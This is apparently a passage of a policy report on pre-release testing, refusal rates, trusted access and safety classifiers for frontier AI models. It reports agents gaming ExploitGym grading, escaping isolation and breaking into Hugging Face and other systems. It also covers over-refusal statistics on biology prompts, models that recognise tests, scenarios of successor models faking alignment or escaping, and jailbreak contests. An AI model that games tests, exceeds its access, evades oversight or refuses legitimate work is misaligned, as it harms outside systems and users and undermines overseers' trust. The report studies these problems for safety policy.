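The results are very different in specialised work. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on protein design and analysis in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, in which the task stayed the same but the protein changed. The three might be an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous bacterium, and a toxin under special government controls. They also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

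| Model | Harmless prompts | Dual-use prompts | Clearly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test but 32.9% in this one. Both figures can be correct, because the average refusal rate over many sensitive subjects can be low even when the rate in one small field is high. If a developer reports only the average, biologists have little idea how often the model will refuse their requests.

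Weidener and colleagues also measured how well each model distinguished dual-use prompts from harmless ones, by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 did best, with a difference of 78.7 percentage points. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts overall, but its difference was only 3.8 points. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 did much worse because it refused more than twice as many harmless ones.

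This measure treats refusal as the right response to dual-use prompts, which is debatable. Some of these prompts are requests for a protein that binds to a toxin, and such a protein could be useful in a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly on the measure because it answered most dual-use prompts, but it refused nearly all the clearly harmful ones and few of the harmless ones. That may be the better result for a developer that wants to support legitimate research on dangerous organisms. A simple count of refusals also leaves out hedged partial answers, which half of the leading models gave to a substantial share of dual-use prompts.

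The figures don't isolate the effect of training either. Anthropic's refusals of the clearly harmful prompts all came from filters around the model, and 99.8% of its refusals in the main test were recorded as coming from them too. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the rates to Anthropic's whole service. Anthropic has acknowledged that its separate classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless requests.

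Some models' refusal rates depended heavily on the instructions that came before the question. In a smaller experiment with five models and 36 of the prompts, Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of these instructions. Refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from other companies, but by at most 7 for the two from Anthropic. A business that builds a product on a model writes its own instructions, so it may get more or fewer refusals than the model gave in a published test.

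Over-refusal does more harm when a model carries out a long task by itself. In a conversation, the user can rephrase the question, but when a model runs a series of programs to design a protein, a refusal at any step can stop the whole process. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of this kind in which three of six leading models refused every task.

A model that gets better at refusing harmful requests can also refuse more legitimate ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate requests.

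## What can tests before release find, and what do they miss?

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses the questions that testers thought to ask. Before release, a developer also needs to know what the model could do if it stopped refusing, and how hard it would be to make it stop.

Developers test models in stages, though the order varies and not every developer completes them all. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field, so testers remove the safeguards or use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer every request. They also test the version meant for the public to see how much of that capability its safeguards let through. Red-teamers attack the safeguards with jailbreaks and other tricks. In some fields, researchers also run trials with human participants to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves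 people's performance on a task.

Outside evaluators may check some of the results, since a developer has an interest in passing its own tests. Finally, the developer can combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Results with and without safeguards

A model that refuses every dangerous request might contain no dangerous knowledge, so that its refusals hardly matter, or it might contain expert knowledge that a single jailbreak would release. Only a test without safeguards can distinguish these cases. Because that test can't show whether the safeguards work, the developer also needs to test the model with them on.

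*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that few companies had published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported what a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models could do, but not how often it still refused, and gave no results with safeguards. Google gave results only with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek reported no safety tests.

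The table shows what Bowen and colleagues would conclude from each combination of results.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe as a closed model if the developer protects the weights | Not ready for any release |

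The researchers tested this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of these and o1 with no more than 15%, a difference that the chemistry scores alone would not have shown.

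This was only a demonstration with 39 dangerous requests, so 15% is about six answers, and the models are now old. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, calls the cut-offs for acceptable scores arbitrary.

Both kinds of test can also underestimate the danger, because someone may later find a jailbreak that the red team missed or a better way to draw out a capability. Outside evaluators were further limited at the time of the survey because they mostly tested the safeguarded versions that companies offered them. Bowen and colleagues want government agencies to have access to unprotected versions as well, but acknowledge that making such a version creates a security risk, since it is the version thieves would most want.

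### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can score well on biology questions without being much help to someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

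For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they made a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

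The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

So few people finished in either group that this result doesn't show the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

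The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that used them, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in one analysis and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

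How far this applies to later models depends on what held the participants back. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a newer model may get right. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. A better model might make less difference with those skills. The trial can't show how much each obstacle mattered, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

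The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested capability more than safeguards.

Trials like this are too slow to precede every release. The results appeared about six months after the last session, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. A smaller trial would be quicker but could easily mislead. For example, 2 of 20 novices might succeed without a model and 5 of 20 with it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five.

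### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A red team usually gives the developer a list of weaknesses. Almost every model has some, so the developer still has to decide whether they are serious enough to prevent a release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through how a hypothetical developer could do this, but it considers only novice attackers with less than $30,000 to spend.

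Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how long this takes. Banning accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

This produces an estimate of *E(r)*, the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting *r* requests answered. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, the work takes *r/Q* days without safeguards and *r/Q + E(r)* days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker gets equally far in both cases, only later:

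*p*<sub>with</sub>(*r/Q + E(r)*) = *p*<sub>without</sub>(*r/Q*)

Here *p(t)* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the attacker spends *t* days on it. Many people will give up before they get that far. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, then the expected damage per year is:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

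The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded model and subtracts *R* for a world without any model. The difference is the harm the release would add.

The table shows a simplified example with invented numbers. Twenty people a year attempt an attack, and those who persist long enough have a 10% chance of success. An attacker needs 300 answers from the model and can make 10 requests a day. The safeguards add 60 days to the time this takes.

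| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.10 |

Releasing the model without safeguards would add 0.76 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.06 with safeguards. If the safeguards delayed an attacker by more than 90 days, working without the model would be quicker.

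In the safety case, the developer releases the model only if the added harm is below a limit set in advance. The red team keeps working after release, because far more people will then be looking for jailbreaks and may share them. If the risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. This reasoning does not hold for attacks that take only a few days.

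The calculation's weakest part is its assumptions about attackers. A red team can measure delay, but there is little evidence on how many people would attempt a rare, large-scale attack or when they would give up. In the table, raising the share of attackers who persist for 90 days from 5% to 10% would more than double the added harm. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Developers can choose pessimistic numbers to be safe, but if they do so at every step, they may restrict a model that poses little danger.

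Even so, the method is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit. A critic who thinks the developer has underestimated how long attackers will keep trying can raise that estimate and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### What a clean result proves

If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests that are representative of real use, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 0.03% at 95% confidence. A model with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup> chance of passing them all, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. For any large number of tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

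A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The real number could be much lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests can't establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

Even this calculation is too optimistic for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for requests that get through and repeat them, rather than picking requests at random. Ten thousand variations on a few questions also provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent questions. On the other hand, if all the tests were dangerous requests, the limit applies only to requests of that kind, which should be a small part of the billion.

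### Models that recognise tests

Tests are also unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on this not happening. They argued in 2025 that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, but a developer would have to show this again for each more capable model.

By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were reasoning explicitly about how the company graded them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that looked up the published version of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they concluded that it would not count unless they also used the intended method. Many therefore kept attacking other systems to pass a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

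These agents' behaviour shows that agents can find out how a test works and change what they do because of it. They were trying to raise their scores, so this is not evidence that they hid dangerous abilities. But testers can't assume that an agent with a high score did the task as intended. In one training task, an agent broke into the testing system, copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward.

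Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in the finished product. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model had the same instructions and surrounding software as in ChatGPT.

### Harm caused by testing

OpenAI ran ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what its models could do. The agents escaped their isolated environment and looked for solutions in other companies' systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

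They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The difficulty of the test probably contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Developers need hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, but an agent that doesn't give up on a task it can't solve may look for a way around it. OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop or ask for help when a task appears impossible.

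OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents use the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI had other monitors that check a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't using them on these tests. It believes the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

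Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their models hacked real systems during tests before release, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had warned in January 2025 that testing just before release comes too late to prevent theft, misuse by employees or a model's own harmful actions inside the company. METR recommended testing models before widespread internal use at the latest, and improving security and monitoring. The Hugging Face attack supports the warning, but also shows that earlier testing can cause harm if the tests are not secure.

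OpenAI now requires that models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have their reasoning monitored in all training and testing where they use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says its response to the incident took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research.

The investigation also showed the limits of outside scrutiny. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's premises. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

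### What the law requires before release

In the United States, developers' legal duties before release mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies choose their own safety practices and gives the government a role in checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that this approach can produce evidence for later rules while the technology changes quickly.

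SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. The requirement also applies to substantially modified versions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Large developers must also publish a safety framework. Every three months, they normally have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers some of the dangers that METR described. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

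New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A comparable Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028. California passed laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI companies, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that these laws do not require any company to be audited.

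Federal law imposes no equivalent duty, and federal measures remain largely voluntary. In November 2026, Tam reported in *United States* that several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none had become law.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. The argument is reasonable, but whether transparency works depends on what companies disclose. A report as vague as Meta's sentence on Llama 3.1 would give a regulator very little to check.

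The European Union asks for more detail before release. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and one way providers can meet them is by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, its risks and its safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must also go through the code's risk management process before a significant update. The second draft of the code, which Bowen and colleagues reviewed, called for comparing the model's risk with and without safeguards.

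## What is gained and lost by delaying a release or limiting who may use it?

A developer whose tests find a dangerous capability can delay the model for everyone, give it only to selected partners, release it to the public with some capabilities withheld, or cancel it. OpenAI and Anthropic between them did all four in 2026.

### Four ways to hold back a model

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in August applied to all its customers and lasted only a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, days after announcing the delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions on security work.

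Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners but never offered it to the public. In April, organisations that secure critical software got access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Mythos is still available only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current version.

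The public got Claude Fable, the version of Mythos with more safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". An update in August reduced the number of questions sent to the other model by about 85% in the company's tests, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there.

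Withholding a few subjects can leave a model nearly as useful for other work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. An average like this is a poor measure of the loss to a virologist, whose whole field is filtered.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited only weeks for the next model, GPT-6.2, which followed in November. The cancellation also protected them from a model that might have gone beyond their instructions. But cancelling a release does not remove the danger inside the company, where staff may still run the model and thieves may steal its weights.

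### What the extra time buys

A delay gives the developer time to repair safeguards before the public can attack them. The update to Fable 5's biology filter suggests how long such repairs take. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the filter should block. It consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

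If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back during that time, people in other fields would have lost weeks of use. Biologists would have gained nothing, because they could use the older model either way. The broad filter was therefore better for users than a delay, if it worked. But a jailbreak would have been more serious because the model was already public, which is the main reason to delay when a developer doubts its filters.

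Defenders can also use the delay to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities were rated critical or high severity.

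Anthropic supplied these figures and considers them an undercount because they come from only some of the partners. The figures are good evidence that defenders used the time, but they don't show how many flaws the partners repaired, or how many flaws attackers would otherwise have found. The benefit was also uneven, because a repair to open-source software helps everyone who installs it, while a repair to a bank's private system mostly helps the bank and its customers.

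The head start may not last long either. On Anthropic's test of multi-stage cyber operations, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released to the public in the same month, scored 67.6% without its safeguards. Within weeks, a public model had at least as much hacking ability by this measure, and filters and monitoring were the main protection against misuse.

### The gap between developers and the public

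Delaying public release does not stop the developer from using the model. Anthropic's staff had the first version of Mythos from 24 February, well before the partners did. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that this gap in access may do more harm than the delay prevents.

The post is mainly about AI systems that could take control from people, or help a small group do so. Suppose a company uses a new model to automate its AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals that its developers did not intend, it may pass them on. The company then tests the successor before public release, but by then the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, influence the release decision or escape. Competition will also push the company to release it. It is therefore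 better to intervene before the first model starts doing the research.

The gap between a developer's newest model and the public's also leaves outsiders with less time to react. If they can use only older models, they may underestimate what the newest ones can do. The developer has abilities that nobody else has, and the public misses useful applications, including safety research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. One guess is that a release to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public one.

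The post tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The author thinks Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level was low.

The author concedes that delay is "good for near-term misuse, unclear for medium-term misuse" and probably makes misuse worse in the long term. Delay keeps dangerous abilities away from attackers for a while. But gradual public release shows people the risks and lets more of them prepare, whereas a sudden jump in abilities after a long delay could catch them unprepared. The balance may differ by subject. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than refusing dangerous cybersecurity requests.

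The author considers plausibly the strongest argument for delay to be that other companies can use a public model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. Public release may therefore speed up the whole field and shorten the leading developer's head start. The author believes the benefits of release outweigh this, but is "far from confident" about the overall conclusion.

The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, which supports the part of the argument about internal use. Releasing the model to the public earlier or later would not have prevented the attack, but better monitoring inside OpenAI might have.

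How much the public knows about a withheld model depends on how much its developer discloses. METR gives the example of a model that makes photorealistic pictures. People who know such a model exists can be more sceptical of pictures, even if they can't use it. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do while withholding it, so people knew something about its abilities without having access. Public use would probably have revealed more about Mythos's ordinary abilities than any announcement. It would have revealed less about the dangerous ones if the public version had blocked them, as Fable 5 did with biology.

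The argument is therefore strongest against long, secret delays during which the developer keeps building on the model. Astra's delay in August came closer to meeting the post's condition than Mythos's did, because OpenAI also delayed parts of the model's development.

### How trusted access works

In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its biological and chemical weapons filters. It checked whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI ran larger trusted access programmes with several levels.

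Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for cybersecurity work, which replaced Glasswing and an earlier programme in October. An organisation starts by applying for the level that fits its work. The table compares these levels with ordinary public access. The last column shows the results when Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each, as Help Net Security reported.

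| Access | Work allowed | Who can have it | Time for review | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Code review, known repairs, finding flaws in one's own source code | Anyone | None | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | A few days | 46 blocked, 4 succeeded |
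| Red Team | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Company and government red teams, testing firms; no individuals | Up to a few weeks | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids | A small group of organisations, reviewed with the US government | Not stated | Not reported |

The developer then checks the applicant. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it added levels for people willing to prove they work in cybersecurity defence. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. CyberScoop reported that the company would apply "strong" know-your-customer rules, the kind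 banks use to verify their clients' identities.

OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, but these targets don't show how many people passed the checks. Automated checks make it feasible to admit that many, but an identity document shows only who someone is. Reviewers can learn more about why a person needs the model by checking their employer or published work, but this slows the review and reduces the number of eligible applicants.

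Approved users get a model with looser filters or different training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. It can also analyse a program for malware or vulnerabilities without the source code. Defenders often need to do this, but the same ability could help an attacker look for flaws.

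Restricting access depends heavily on the check of who gets it, as Anthropic's test shows. With Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 attempts (68%), close to its published score of 67.6% without safeguards. An approved red team therefore gets practically all of the model's ability on these tasks. Anthropic still blocks some actions at this level, including deploying ransomware, but a criminal who passed the check would face few obstacles to most other attacks until someone noticed.

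Anthropic therefore normally requires Mythos users to let it retain their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations may keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing. Anthropic plans to replace this exception with a system that stores the records on the customer's infrastructure and monitors them automatically. The exception matters because one platform that resold access to Claude had used a service without data retention to hide its customers' requests.

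If the developer sees signs of misuse in the records, it can intervene. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Removing a person's access limits further damage, but that person keeps whatever the model has already produced.

A developer does not always know who benefits from the access it approves. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described a partner programme in which approved security vendors can use OpenAI's model in services for their customers. This brings better tools to companies too small to apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then relies on the vendor to notice a customer who is testing someone else's systems.

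Anthropic has a similar programme for biology. In August, it still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, while it worked with the US government on access to Mythos and enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic describes the participants as vetted, but has published less about the programme's levels and review times than for cybersecurity.

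### Two toxin projects

Anthropic argues for checking biologists as well as their questions, partly because of two cases in its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

In one case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, then developed a system that generated new molecules and optimised their properties. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, which is plausible because venom has led to medicines before. For example, scientists developed captopril, which treats high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure.

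However, the atlas covered molecules that paralyse as well as molecules that relieve pain. Some of the possible products came from toxins placed under export controls because they could be used as incapacitating agents. The project was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins and about the use of AI for biological weapons.

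The other researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins by computer, also with mostly medical aims, as part of a national research programme. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of these agents vague in the progress reports they wrote with it.

Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic designed it to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these were experienced scientists designing new molecules. A stricter classifier could have blocked them, but it would also have blocked people developing medicines with the same methods.

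Most of the warning signs lay outside any single scientific question: the source of funding, the location, the instruction to be vague and the effort to hide where the user was. Even these signs did not show what the researchers wanted, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It banned both accounts in May for using Claude from regions it does not serve, which it could do without determining the purpose of the research.

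Anthropic concludes that trusted access is "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support the weaker claim that a classifier alone cannot distinguish legitimate research from weapons work. Checking institutions has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a real laboratory can do both. The report gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even an honest applicant may therefore not know what their results will be used for.

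The checks could still help by making it harder to use a false identity and by giving the developer someone to contact when the work changes. Evidence from outside the company would make them more convincing. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that Anthropic's findings about biological weapons met some scepticism, and the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents. Withholding the names protects scientists who may be innocent, but it also means outsiders cannot check the company's assessment of them.

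### Who bears the cost

Limiting access lets a company avoid delaying a model for everyone, but it shifts much of the burden to people with legitimate uses for the missing capability. Some lose time while they wait for approval. Others, such as an independent tester who wants Anthropic's Red Team Access, can't qualify at all. When Fable 5 came out, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model.

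Approved users give up some privacy. A security team's requests may describe flaws it has not yet repaired, and a drug company's may reveal an unpublished molecule. Keeping records for thirty days helps the developer find misuse, but the records would also be valuable to a thief or a competitor. Storing them on the customer's own systems reduces this risk, though the customer still has to accept monitoring of its work.

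Access also depends on where an organisation is. After US export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models in mid-2026, the company restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic also reviews each applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign power company that wants this access to test its own grid needs approval through a process that involves another country's government. This may be a reasonable precaution against espionage, but it can leave defenders outside the US with weaker tools than their attackers.

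Finally, the system relies on the judgement of companies that have their own interests. Anthropic decides which biologists can use Mythos while pursuing drug research itself. Business Standard reported that Anthropic had bought the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio for about $400 million and set up a laboratory for physical experiments, though a spokesperson said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. This is not evidence that Anthropic has turned away a competitor, but a rejected applicant in the same field would have reason to want someone else to decide. Government reviewers could do so, but access would then depend more on national policy.

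## How well do filters on a running model work, and whom do they block by mistake?

Most people who use a model never go through an identity check, so the developer has to judge them by what they ask. For this, the developer relies mainly on classifiers that check requests and answers as the model runs. Anthropic has described in detail how it builds classifiers against weapons requests, and the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how broad filters affect ordinary users.

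### Written rules and artificial examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether an answer is correct, so getting past the safeguards on one question is of little use. But a universal jailbreak in effect gives the novice a model with no safeguards.

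The method starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Under the rules on chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry or list common medications, but it may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The rules on allowed content are meant to limit refusals of harmless requests.

A model trained only to be helpful then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless requests from a contractor. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

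These examples train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues got better results when the score was the highest estimate so far:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = max(*q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>, …, *q*<sub>t</sub>)

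Here *q*<sub>i</sub> is the estimate after token *i*. The system stops the answer as soon as *p*<sub>t</sub> passes a set threshold. The maximum suits this filter because a stop is final and later harmless text cannot undo it.

The first prototype was hard to break but refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic's post on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype for a prize of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

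Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of conversations in which it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

The classifiers blocked 95% of a fixed set of artificial attacks, but people who could learn from their failures got past them in less than a week. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over a real attacker: an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

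### A cheap check on everything and a stronger one on the rest

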